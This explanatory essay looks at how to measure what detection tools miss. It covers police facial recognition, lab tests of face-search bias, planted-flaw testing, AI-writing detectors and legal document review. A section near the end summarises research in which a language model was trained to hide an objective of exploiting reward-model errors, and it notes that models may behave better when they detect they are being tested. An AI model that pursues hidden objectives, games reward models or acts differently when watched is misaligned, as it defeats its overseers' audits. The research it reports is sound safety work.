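In 2026 British Transport Police, the railway force, scanned more than 500,000 faces in this way at a cost of about £320,000. The cameras raised one alert, which was false. The Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true. Bot Mutiny reports that police in Western Australia made 122 arrests during a five-month trial that scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced nine false alerts.

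London's cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces, which works out at one true alert for every 1,520. At that rate, 500,000 faces on the railway should have produced about 330 true alerts:

500,000 × 2,067 / 3,147,000 ≈ 328

Bad luck can't explain why the railway had no true alerts. At London's rate, it would have had about 328. If true alerts occur independently, the chance of seeing none is then e⁻³²⁸, a decimal point followed by more than 140 zeros. Even at a fiftieth of London's rate, the chance would be only about 1 in 700. By the rule of three, the railway's underlying rate was probably no higher than one true alert per 167,000 faces, which would make London's at least 100 times as high.

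The calculation treats each scan as a different person, although railway passengers often pass the same camera twice a day. But even if the trial scanned only 25,000 different people, 20 times each, London's rate would still give about 16 true alerts, and the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 10 million.

Western Australia is a less exact comparison because its police counted arrests, and a true alert doesn't always lead to an arrest. For example, police may list someone to check that he is obeying a court order, and find that he is. Arrests should therefore understate the number of true alerts, but even at Western Australia's arrest rate, the railway would have had about 44 arrests.

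Smaller deployments show how much the number of faces matters. The camera at Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces over three days and produced no alerts. At London's rate, that many faces would produce 1.3 true alerts on average, with about a 1 in 4 chance of none, so the result needs no special explanation. Police tried Holyhead again later that month with a watchlist of 4,867 entries, two and a half times as long as the first, and again had no alerts, but that attempt lasted only 48 minutes, according to *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*.

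Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,000 faces when they first used the technology, according to *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026). At London's rate, that many faces would produce about 37 true alerts, so a force that got none would have good reason to ask why. The railway trial was much larger. Police in England and Wales had scanned 13.3 million faces in 613 deployments by September 2025, according to a consultancy's analysis reported in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025). That is an average of about 21,700 faces per deployment, so the railway trial scanned as many faces as 23 average deployments without finding a wanted person.

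### Watchlist, site or threshold

The number of true alerts depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past and how many of those the software recognises. Three obvious explanations for the railway's result are that the watchlist was too short, the cameras were in the wrong place or the threshold was too high. The trial's one false alert helps in choosing between them.

London had 10 false alerts in 3.1 million scans. At the same rate, the railway would have had 1.6, and it had one. So the railway's cameras seem to have produced false alerts about as often as London's did, but no true ones.

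The false alert is evidence against a very high threshold as the reason for so few alerts. To reduce 328 expected alerts to three, the threshold would have had to cut the software's sensitivity from the 89% in the government's factsheet to below 1%. Strangers usually score much lower than real matches, so a threshold that blocked nearly every real match should have blocked the false one too.

The one false alert is also evidence against the explanation that the watchlist was too short. Each entry on the list is another chance for an innocent passer-by to resemble someone, so a list a hundredth as long should produce about a hundredth as many false alerts. With a list that short, the chance of even one false alert on the railway would have been less than 1 in 60. But one alert is weak evidence, and a moderately shorter list combined with a quieter site would fit the figures reasonably well.

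A watchlist of reasonable length that had the wrong people on it for that place would fit the results better. If the list contained people wanted in other parts of the country, or people who don't take trains, the software would still occasionally mistake a stranger for one of them, but nobody on the list would be there to find. A poor choice of site would produce the same results. If London's officers take their cameras to streets where they expect to find wanted people, while the railway's cameras faced the morning commute, we should expect a large difference. Some wanted people may also have seen the police signs and used another entrance, although London's police put up signs too.

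A technical fault could cause the same pattern. If the watchlist photographs were badly compressed, like the Scottish custody pictures, the software might fail to recognise the people in them but still produce an occasional false match.

Police could distinguish between these explanations fairly easily by running the Metropolitan Police's watchlist on the railway's cameras for a day. If the site was as good as London's usual ones, 20,000 faces should produce about 13 true alerts, which would show that the original list was the problem. No true alerts would point to the site or the equipment, and officers could find out which by adding some colleagues to the list and having them walk past.

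A second London trial shows that the number of false alerts means little on its own. The Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces in Croydon with remotely monitored cameras and announced "just one false alert", according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Statewatch, which monitors policing and civil liberties, points out that the force hadn't released the full evaluation, so nobody outside could check the claim. If the claim is true, the Croydon trial had as many false alerts as the railway trial, from nearly the same number of scans. The force presented this result as a success, although it was part of a failure on the railway.

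Whether the cost is worthwhile also depends on the number of hits. The railway trial cost about 64p per face. At London's hit rate, it would have cost a little under £1,000 for each wanted person recognised, which many police forces might gladly pay if the crimes were serious. The trial had no true alerts, so the £320,000 bought only information about where or how not to use the cameras, and that is worth the money only if the police find out whether the location or the method was the problem.

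### Errors per scan or errors per alert

Police and their critics often disagree about how accurate live cameras are even when they accept the same counts. Bot Mutiny reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputed how police in Western Australia calculated their error rate. The dispute is over whether to divide the nine errors by all the faces scanned or only by the alerts.

| | Faces scanned | Correct hits | False alerts | False alerts per scan | Share of alerts that were false |
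|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | 500,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 100% |
| London | 3.1 million | 2,067 | 10 | 1 in 315,000 | 0.5% |
| Western Australia | 1.38 million | 122 arrests | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | at most 7% |

(The last figure assumes that each arrest in Western Australia followed its own correct alert. There may have been other correct alerts without an arrest, which would make the share smaller.)

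By the first measure, the railway's cameras were the most accurate of the three. By the second, they were wrong every time.

Dividing false alerts by scans shows roughly how likely the camera is to flag an innocent person who walks past. The result is close to the false-positive rate, because hardly anyone who passes is on the list. But it makes almost any system look excellent. If all 2,077 of London's alerts had been false, the error rate per scan would have been 0.07%, and the force could still have called its cameras more than 99.9% accurate.

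An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know what share of alerts are false, as does anyone who wants to know how many of the people police stop are innocent. This measure has a weakness too, because it depends on the base rate. On a street with no wanted people, every alert would be false, however good the software. The railway's 100% is also based on only one alert, so a single additional true alert would have halved it.

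For a public decision about live cameras, errors per alert seem more useful to me than errors per scan, because police stop people in response to alerts. Police should still publish both, along with the raw counts.

The number of errors police report also depends on what they count as a false alert. In Western Australia, a person reviewed each alert, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026). If a reviewer dismisses a bad match on the screen and nobody approaches the passer-by, one force might record an error and another might not, so the second would report fewer errors with the same software.

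Both measures are also averages, and some people face a much higher risk than others. CaraComp cites research, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, on the system that performed best in March 2025. Its false-positive rate among men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50 was tiny compared with the rate among women from West Africa older than 65, which was 358 times as high. A rate of 1 in 315,000 for a whole crowd could therefore greatly understate the risk for some people in it.

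### What the counts leave out

A count of confirmed matches doesn't measure some of the benefits of face search, such as the time it saves. Scottish officers told the reviewers that a child abuse case with 10,000 images, which used to take up to three days to review, now takes about an hour before the final human check. In one case with several victims, the software sorted the footage by child, which spared officers many hours of watching it.

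A hit can also be more or less useful than it seems, depending on what police would have done without it. If officers already know where a wanted man lives, an alert in the street only saves them a trip to his home. A hit was more useful than it seemed when Swedish police asked for help identifying a teenage girl in abuse images. The software matched her to earlier pictures that police had also failed to identify, so the match didn't supply a name. But in the earlier pictures she was wearing a school uniform, which investigators traced to the west of Scotland, where police found her and made her safe.

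The biggest gap in the counts is the wanted people whom the software missed. London's 2,067 true alerts are compatible with very different numbers of them:

| If the cameras recognised this share of listed people | Listed people who walked past | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | about 2,320 | about 260 |
| 60% | about 3,450 | about 1,380 |
| 30% | about 6,890 | about 4,820 |

(For simplicity, the table counts someone who walks past twice as two people.)

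The 89% is the factsheet's figure, and the rate in a real crowd may be lower, since people look down at their phones and walk behind one another, but the alert count would be 2,067 in every row. Nobody can check the faces afterwards, because the system immediately deletes the biometric data of any face that doesn't match, and police destroy the watchlist after each operation, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition*. There is a good reason for this, since police would otherwise keep the faces of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. But forces therefore have to plan any check for misses before they switch on the cameras.

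Police Scotland has a similar problem with its searches of stored photographs. Within 48 hours, it deletes probe images that didn't lead to a match. If officers search for a burglar in March and another force arrests him for the first time in May, the national database won't connect the two by itself, and the March search stays on record as finding nothing. That result was correct at the time because his photograph wasn't yet in the database, but the records would look the same if it had been there and the software had missed it.

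The range is wider still on the railway, where there were no true alerts. If the cameras could recognise 89% of the people on the watchlist, probably no more than three or four of them walked past. If a fault had reduced that share to 1%, as many as 300 could have.

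## Tests in which the right answer is known

Testers can count a street camera's missed faces and false matches by searching for people they can already identify. In ordinary use, nobody can count the wanted people the camera misses, because nobody knows who walked past.

### How the laboratory tested the police software

The National Physical Laboratory tested the software behind the Police National Database on photographs of 401 people, which the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. The subjects were police cadets and people from acting and extras agencies. They sat for arrest-style portraits, were photographed with a phone and an ordinary digital camera, and took selfies.

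The testers put one portrait of each person into a database with about 180,000 real custody photographs. They used 3,513 of the other pictures as probe images, so the database contained a right answer for each search. In another 3,914 searches, they left the person's portrait out of the database, so any face the software returned was a false match.

| Threshold | Person not in the database: software returned a wrong face | Person in the database: software found them |
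|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

Each time the threshold is lowered, it adds fewer correct results for every false one. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 71 more of every 1,000 people who are there to be found, and adds 27 false results for every 1,000 people who aren't there. Almost all the results added by lowering it again to 0.70 are the wrong faces.

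This makes the government's claim about the software less impressive. Its *Summary* gives a sensitivity of over 99% at the setting police use, but no overall false-positive rate. In the table, sensitivity is above 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to well over 30%. With no threshold, the software would find nearly everybody, but it would also return wrong faces in every search for somebody who wasn't there.

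The results are also less precise than thousands of independent searches would give, because searches using pictures of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the 401 people than to the 3,914 photographs. The laboratory estimates the standard error of the 2.7% figure at 0.5 percentage points, about twice what it would be if every photograph showed a different person.

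Counting unreadable photographs as empty results stops software from scoring better by rejecting difficult pictures. If the testers had left unreadable photographs out, a program that rejected the hardest third could have scored 100% on the rest. But when the person isn't in the database, an empty result is correct, so an unreadable photograph improves the software's score. A program that couldn't read any pictures would have a false-positive rate of zero. The laboratory had only one unreadable probe image, so the choice hardly affected its results, but it could matter a lot with footage from a dark street.

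Photographs in the database can be unreadable too. When the software can't extract a face from one, it may store a blank record that looks like any other but can never be matched, so every search for that person will return nothing.

The testers also knew the right answer, so they could notice much more easily than police officers that a search had gone wrong. An officer searching for an unknown burglar has less reason to question an empty list and try again with the eyes marked by hand.

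### Errors that fall unevenly

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It also varied with age, from 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 to 0.1% for people over 41. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white people.

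These errors mostly harm people whose photographs are already in the database. If police search for an unknown woman and the software returns somebody who looks like her, that person may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the woman in the probe image isn't directly affected.

A threshold of 0.90 removed all the false matches in the test, but the software then missed about 13% of Black people who were in the database, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. So an empty result at that threshold is much weaker evidence that somebody isn't in the database if they are Black than if they are Asian.

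The uneven errors also mean that two police forces using the same software and threshold could have very different hit rates if they search for different groups of people, even if neither gets a correct match. The laboratory calculated how often the software would return a face at a threshold of 0.70 if none of the people searched for were in the database. It would do so in 34% of searches with equal numbers from each ethnic and gender group, and in 13% with the mix of people police actually arrest, most of whom are white men.

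### When police raised the threshold

In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK, ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias. According to council documents that Liberty Investigates obtained with the Guardian, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

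The data-protection regulator, the ICO, didn't hear about the bias for more than a year. Its deputy commissioner wrote in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* on 5 December 2025 that the ICO had learned of it only the week before.

Were the forces losing real leads or just lists of strangers? The laboratory's results allow a rough answer. Rearranging the formula for the hit rate gives the base rate:

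base rate = (hit rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the stricter setting was 0.90, where the laboratory measured a sensitivity of 91.9% and no false matches, a hit rate of 14% would mean that about 15% of the people police searched for were in the database (0.14 / 0.919). The looser setting can't find people who aren't in the database, so at most 15% of its searches could have returned the right face. But 56% of its searches returned a face, so at least 41% of all searches, or 73% of those that returned a face, would have returned only wrong ones.

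On these figures, the stricter setting was much better. For every 1,000 searches, it removed about 408 lists that contained only wrong faces and lost about 12 correct leads.

But if all the earlier hits had been right, the same change would have lost three-quarters of them. The share of searches with a correct lead would have fallen from 56% to 14%, and detectives would have had good reason to complain.

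The difference between these two cases comes down to how well the software recognised real police images at the stricter setting:

| Sensitivity at the stricter setting | People sought who were in the database | Earlier hits that included the right face | Correct leads lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 15% | 27% | 8% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 56% | 100% | 75% |

(The table assumes that the looser setting found everybody who was in the database and that every hit at the stricter setting was right.)

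The hit rate falls from 56% to 14% in every row, so hit rates alone can't show whether the council was right to raise the threshold or right to lower it again.

Other evidence makes the last row very unlikely. If 56% of searches had found the right person, Police Scotland should have had about 2,100 correct matches from its 3,813 searches in 2023–24, before the change. Reviewers found 57. Many matches may have gone unrecorded, but it is hard to believe that 97% did. Choosing between the first two rows is harder, because police photographs are worse than the laboratory's and the software probably missed more matches in them.

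Police could have settled this quite easily by taking 100 old searches that had led to a confirmed identification and rerunning them at the stricter setting. If about 92 still returned the right person, the forces had lost very little, but if only 25 did, the new setting was losing most of their leads. The documents that Liberty Investigates describes give the fall in possible matches and the forces' complaints, which don't show how many correct matches were lost.

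Even if the first row is right, a detective might reasonably prefer the looser setting. It produces one extra correct lead for every 34 lists with only wrong faces. If dismissing a list took ten minutes, each extra lead would require just under six hours of work, which is not much time in a murder investigation.

However, this calculation assumes that officers dismiss the wrong faces. According to CaraComp, the police inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without checking them enough. The people most at risk are those the software most often gets wrong. At a threshold of 0.70, the laboratory's searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a wrong face 71.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% for white men.

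The council and the Home Office wouldn't tell Liberty Investigates what threshold police now use, but the 74% hit rate for the year to March 2026 suggests it is still loose.

### Why the laboratory's rates may not carry over

The estimate that 15% of people sought were in the database depends little on the threshold. It would be 14% if the stricter setting was 0.85 instead of 0.90, and 12% if it was 0.80. The estimate depends much more on whether the laboratory's error rates hold for real searches, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

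One reason is that the Police National Database, with about 19 million photographs, is roughly 100 times as large as the laboratory's. Every extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to look like the person in the probe image.

If each photograph had the same small chance of being a false match, a false-positive rate of 2.7% with 180,000 photographs would become about 94% with 100 times as many. The laboratory saw no false matches at the stricter setting of 0.90, but by the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.08%. In a database 100 times as large, that would become about 7%, and roughly half of the hits at that setting could have been wrong.

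These figures are probably too high. The laboratory filled its database with equal numbers of photographs from six ethnic and gender groups, so Black women made up about a sixth of it. They made up only about 1% of the people in the arrest figures the laboratory used. If the national database has a mix similar to those arrest figures, it contains about six times as many photographs of Black women as the laboratory's did. The software's false matches were concentrated among Black women, so the number of false matches should rise in the national database, but by much less than its total size suggests.

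Photographs can also be worse in real use than they were in the test. There, a typical face had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook any of their own pictures that came out blurred. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that face recognition does worse with poor CCTV and with old or low-resolution custody images, so both of the images being compared can be poor. A poor image usually lowers the score of a true match, so a strict threshold misses more true matches than it did in the test.

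Real searches also seem to differ from the test. If the first row of the table above is right, the looser setting returned a wrong face in about 48% of searches for people who weren't in the database. The laboratory found a rate of 32.6% at its loosest reported threshold, and 13% after adjusting for the mix of people police arrest. So either police used a lower threshold than any in the laboratory's table, or the software produced many more false matches in practice.

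Officers' habits also affect the figures. An officer who gets an empty result may try another picture of the same person, which adds another search to the total.

A better test would use the same method on more realistic material. Volunteers could walk through a shop at night, and the testers could use stills from its ordinary security camera as probe images. The testers could also search the real database after adding the volunteers' portraits, with suitable safeguards for the other people's portraits in it. They would still know the right answer to every search, and the error rates would be much closer to those in a detective's searches.

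### A replacement with a perfect score

The government has bought software from Idemia to replace the current system. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test of it with the same photographs. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on its own scale, the software found every person who was in the database and never returned a wrong face for anyone who wasn't.

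Since the old software already ranked faces almost perfectly, the improvement is in separating true matches from strangers. The old software gave some strangers higher scores than some true matches, so no threshold could accept every true match and reject every stranger. With the new software, there was a gap between the two groups' scores.

Software with a perfect score may still make mistakes. With no misses in 3,513 searches, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 miss in 1,200 for similar pictures, if the pictures are independent. If some people's faces are hard to recognise in any picture, counting the 401 people instead is safer, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 130. The test was also too easy to show how good the new software is, because software can't score above 100%. Harder pictures would show where it starts to fail.

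The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the technology "highly accurate and without bias", but the claim about bias needs a similar qualification. The National Physical Laboratory found no differences between groups within the ideal range of thresholds, where there were no errors at all. When the threshold was low enough to produce false matches in 5% of searches, the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. When it was high enough to miss 5% of people, the technology missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. If poor photographs cause errors at the ideal setting, those errors may also differ between groups.

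Police forces weren't yet using the software generally in November 2026. In December 2025 the government planned to begin operational tests early in 2026, but the Home Office now says forces can start to roll it out in 2027.

When they do, some officers may be disappointed. If 15% of the people they search for are in the database, perfect software will return a face in 15% of searches and nothing in the other 85%. Forces rejected almost the same hit rate in 2024. Somebody will need to warn officers that fewer results can mean better software, or they may ask for a lower threshold again.

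Sometimes more results do mean better software, though. Police upgraded the database's face search in 2021, and Liberty Investigates reports that Home Office tests the next year found a sevenfold increase in correct matches. If both versions searched for the same people, the old one could have found at most one in seven of those who were in the database. Low sensitivity is a convincing explanation for many of the old version's empty results, although nobody could have learned this from its hit rate.

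### Planting things to find

Laboratory tests are usually separate from real work, but testers can also hide known targets among real cases and count how many a tool finds. Airports test screeners this way by showing them fake images of weapons among real bags.

Testers can also use planted targets to estimate how many real ones there are. Ecologists count fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, tag them and put them back, then see what share of them turns up in the next catch. If they catch half of the tagged fish, they have probably caught about half of the others too.

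Suppose a tester plants S targets and the tool finds s of them, along with n real ones. Its sensitivity on the planted targets is s/S. If it is equally good at finding real ones, then n is about s/S times the real total, which gives:

real total ≈ n × S / s

For example, a tester might plant 50 flaws in a program. If a tool finds 40 of them and 12 real flaws, the estimated number of real flaws is 12 × 50 / 40 = 15, so the tool probably missed about three real ones.

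The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The tool might have found all 12 real flaws, or there might have been just over 20 in total. Planting more flaws would allow a more precise estimate of the tool's sensitivity, but luck would still affect how many of the few real flaws it found.

This method is especially useful when a tool finds nothing real. The formula then gives an estimate of zero, which can seem too certain, but the planted flaws also show how likely the tool was to miss something. If it found 40 of the 50 planted flaws, it has about a 20% chance of missing any real flaw of similar difficulty. If there were two such flaws, it would miss both only 4% of the time, assuming the misses were independent. So there is probably one real flaw at most. Without the planted flaws, an empty result could also mean that the tool wasn't working at all.

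The main problem is that planted targets may be easier to find than real ones. Suppose the tool finds 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of real ones. If it found 12 real flaws, there were about 30 in total and it missed about 18. A tester who applied the 80% rate to real flaws would estimate that it had missed only three. Planting 5,000 flaws instead of 50 wouldn't correct that estimate, because it would only make the 80% figure more precise.

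Planted targets can also be too hard to find. A tester who wants to challenge a tool might hide flaws much subtler than ordinary programming mistakes, and would then overestimate how many real flaws the tool had missed. The best planted targets are usually copies of real ones. In software, a tester could put back flaws that programmers found and fixed years ago, although these may be easier to find than flaws nobody has found yet.

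### Planted flaws in real software

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used planted flaws to test AI systems in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams tried to find and fix security flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted some flaws in the code. Together, the systems found 54 of these, roughly 80%, as well as 18 real flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws.

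A simple use of the formula gives an almost certainly too low estimate of about 22 real flaws in total (18 / 0.8), of which the systems missed about four. The planted flaws were new, whereas the real ones had survived years of checks by programmers and automated tools, which had presumably removed most of the easy ones. Some tasks also gave the systems a recent change to the code and asked what was wrong with it, so they knew roughly where to look for the planted flaw.

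The figures also combine seven systems. If you run only one of them on your own code, it will probably find fewer flaws than all seven would together, so finding nothing will be less reassuring.

Because the organisers had planted flaws, they could still measure what share of them the systems found. If the competition had used only real flaws and the systems had found 18, nobody would have known whether that was most of them or a tiny fraction. The 80% shows that the systems can find many flaws of the kind the organisers planted. False alarms were also easy to detect, because a system could prove a flaw was real by supplying an input that triggered it.

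### A planted objective

Planting something in an AI model for people to find is harder, because it may be an objective rather than a line of code. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it.

The objective involved reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers gave the chatbot made-up documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. It began to exploit others too, including ones it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

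The four teams didn't know the objective, but three of them found it. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers and used tools that look for meaningful patterns inside the model. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, didn't find the objective.

This is encouraging evidence that an audit can find a hidden objective, but three of four teams succeeding is a very small sample. If each team had the same chance of success, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also had different access, so it's more useful to compare how they worked than to average their results. The three successful teams could do much more than talk to the model, so their success is weak evidence that an outside auditor who can only talk to a model would also succeed.

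The exercise used only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. A team that always reported a hidden objective could be right in this test and still be wrong about every model without one. To measure the false-positive rate, researchers would need to include some models without hidden objectives and not tell the teams which ones they were.

The planted objective may also have been unusually easy to find. The researchers taught it through documents that described the relevant mistakes, so the training data contained evidence of it. If a model developed a bad objective by itself, there might not be any such documents.

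Another difficulty is that a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested. A face-search program scores a photograph the same way whether a scientist or a detective uploads it, but a chatbot can detect from the question that the situation looks artificial. If it then behaves better than usual, the auditors will find nothing wrong, and their result will apply only to situations that the model classifies as tests.

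Something similar happened with much simpler technology when Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. The company admitted this in 2015. The tests measured emissions correctly, but the cars polluted much more on the road. More tests of the same kind would have given the same wrong answer. Researchers discovered the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

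Auditors of AI models can try to make their tests look like ordinary use, or look inside the model for signs of a hidden motive. Trying these methods on models with known, planted objectives helps show which ones work, provided those models are as good at noticing tests as the models the auditors worry about.

### When a test goes out of date

Even a realistic test can become useless if the thing the tool looks for changes. This happens with software that detects AI writing, because people keep switching to new AI models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how quickly such detectors fail.

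Researchers took 4,000 summaries of scientific papers published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and had 23 AI models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. They then trained detectors to distinguish the rewrites from the originals, and set the threshold so that each detector would wrongly flag 1% of human-written summaries.

Detectors trained on a model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites. But a new model usually arrives before anyone has trained a detector on it, so the researchers also tested detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models. For 18 of the 20 models they could test this way, the detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, although they had caught over 99% for the Meta model released just before Muse-Glimmer.

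The failure would be easy to misread. Suppose AI has rewritten one in five of the summaries a journal receives. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 21% of all summaries. If authors then switch to a model whose rewrites the detector catches only 3.8% of the time, it will flag about 1.6%. The editors might think their policy against AI writing had worked, although just as many authors were using AI as before.

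They wouldn't discover this by checking for false alarms. The human-written summaries haven't changed, so the detector would still wrongly flag only 1% of them. But its empty results would be nearly worthless, because about 20% of the summaries it passed would be AI rewrites, the same share as in all the summaries the journal received.

Nakajima and Mizuno found that the failures were related to vocabulary. For each pair of models, they measured the difference in word frequencies on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no words in common). The greater the difference, the worse a detector trained on one model did on the other (a correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors.

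This could give editors an early warning. They could collect some rewrites from each new model and compare the words with those in the detector's training examples. If the words differ a lot, they should test the detector again before trusting it. The researchers caution that the correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary causes the failures, but the comparison can still be useful as a warning.

Training on every model helps, but it has drawbacks. The researchers ran 23 detectors together, one for each model, and flagged a summary if any one of the detectors did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written summaries, because the detectors made partly different mistakes. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed about a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites even though its training data included examples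 of them.

Updating a detector can also make it worse at catching text from older models. Detectors trained on any of OpenAI's three latest models in the study caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. Journals still receive text written with older models, so they need to keep testing for it.

The researchers also tested Pangram, a commercial detector that the AI conference NeurIPS used in 2026 to screen papers for one of its tracks. The conference rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4% of that track, without review. In the test, Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written summaries. If its error rate is as low for whole papers, very few of its flags should be false alarms.

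Pangram's empty results are much less reliable. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. If an editor thinks there is a 20% chance that an author used Muse-Glimmer to rewrite a summary, a verdict of "fully human-written" should lower that estimate only to about 17%.

The study covers summaries from a single journal, and the AI models rewrote them completely, so detectors may do better or worse with whole papers or lightly edited text. Pangram's makers retired the tested version on September 30, 2026, so somebody will have to repeat the test to find out how much the current version misses.

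## Checking the cases a tool passed over

Testers can also measure what a tool misses by going back to real cases in which it found nothing and checking them another way. This avoids the worry that the test material was too easy or out of date, but it takes deliberate effort. When a stadium scanner raises an alarm, a guard opens the bag and learns within a minute whether the alarm was right, but if there is no alarm, the owner takes the bag inside and nobody learns whether the scanner missed something.

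Verification bias distorts estimates of a tool's accuracy because people check its hits far more often than its empty results. Suppose a scan finds 60 of the 100 cancers in a group of patients. Doctors biopsy everyone with a hit and a random 5% of the others, so they find 2 of the 40 missed cancers. A hospital that counted only confirmed cancers would think the scan had caught 60 of 62, or 97%, when its true sensitivity is 60%.

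Because the doctors chose the 5% at random, the hospital can correct the figure. Each missed cancer they found represents about 20, so the 2 they found suggest about 40 in total. If they had picked patients with worrying symptoms, the hospital wouldn't know how many missed cancers each one represented. If they had checked only the hits, the scan would seem to have missed nothing.

### Sampling the discarded documents

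In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may have to search millions of emails, so its lawyers use software to predict which ones are relevant. Most of the collection ends up in a discard pile that nobody reads, and the other side wonders what is in it.

The usual check is an elusion test, which estimates the share of discarded documents that are relevant. The lawyers count the discarded documents and draw a random sample from them. Someone who knows the case reads the sample and marks the relevant documents. The share of the sample marked relevant is the elusion rate. Multiplying that rate by the number of discarded documents estimates how many relevant documents the search missed.

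Suppose the pile contains a million documents, and 6 of a sample of 3,000 prove relevant. The elusion rate is 0.2%, so the search missed about 2,000 documents. Whether that is a good result depends on how many it found:

| | Search that found 8,000 | Search that found 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Elusion rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Relevant documents missed | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80% | 20% |
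| 95% confidence interval for recall | 65% to 92% | 10% to 41% |

The intervals are wide because they depend on only six documents in the sample. The number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 730 to 4,350.

The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, while recall is the share of all relevant documents that the software finds. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that people often confuse the two and take an elusion rate of 3% to mean a recall of 97%. In one of their examples, the elusion rate is 5% and recall is 55%. The software discards 900,000 of a million documents, and 5% of those, or 45,000, are relevant. It finds the other 55,000 relevant documents.

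Lawyers also tend to overestimate how much their searches find when they have no figures. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which experienced lawyers searched by keyword and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%. Presumably the documents they saw were relevant enough that they had no reason to think about the others.

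A wide interval for the elusion rate matters less if the search found far more than it missed. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR* (TAR, or technology-assisted review, is the trade's name for these searches). If a sample of 1,078 documents contains three relevant ones, the elusion rate could be between 0.06% and 0.81%, but recall is still between 83% and 99%.

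When relevant documents are rare and the search is mediocre, estimating recall precisely takes a lot of reading. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that an estimate within five percentage points requires about 385 relevant documents in the sample, not 385 documents in total. In the example with 10,000 relevant documents in roughly a million, a random sample would need about 38,500 documents to include that many. At a minute per document, reading them would take about 640 hours, compared with 50 hours for the sample of 3,000.

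### Documents lost before they reach the pile

An elusion test can measure the discard pile accurately and still give a badly wrong estimate of recall. In a common type of search, the software picks documents for people to read, they mark each one as relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses their answers to choose the next ones. The discard pile contains only the documents that nobody read. If a reviewer marks a relevant email as irrelevant, the email isn't handed over, but it isn't in the pile either, so the elusion test can't find it. The mistake may also lead the software to rank similar emails lower.

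ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, works through a hypothetical case with 5 million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and 4 million go unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 are relevant, which gives a recall of 76%. But samples of the other two groups show that reviewers wrongly marked 25,000 documents as relevant and 300,000 as irrelevant, so recall is really 37%.

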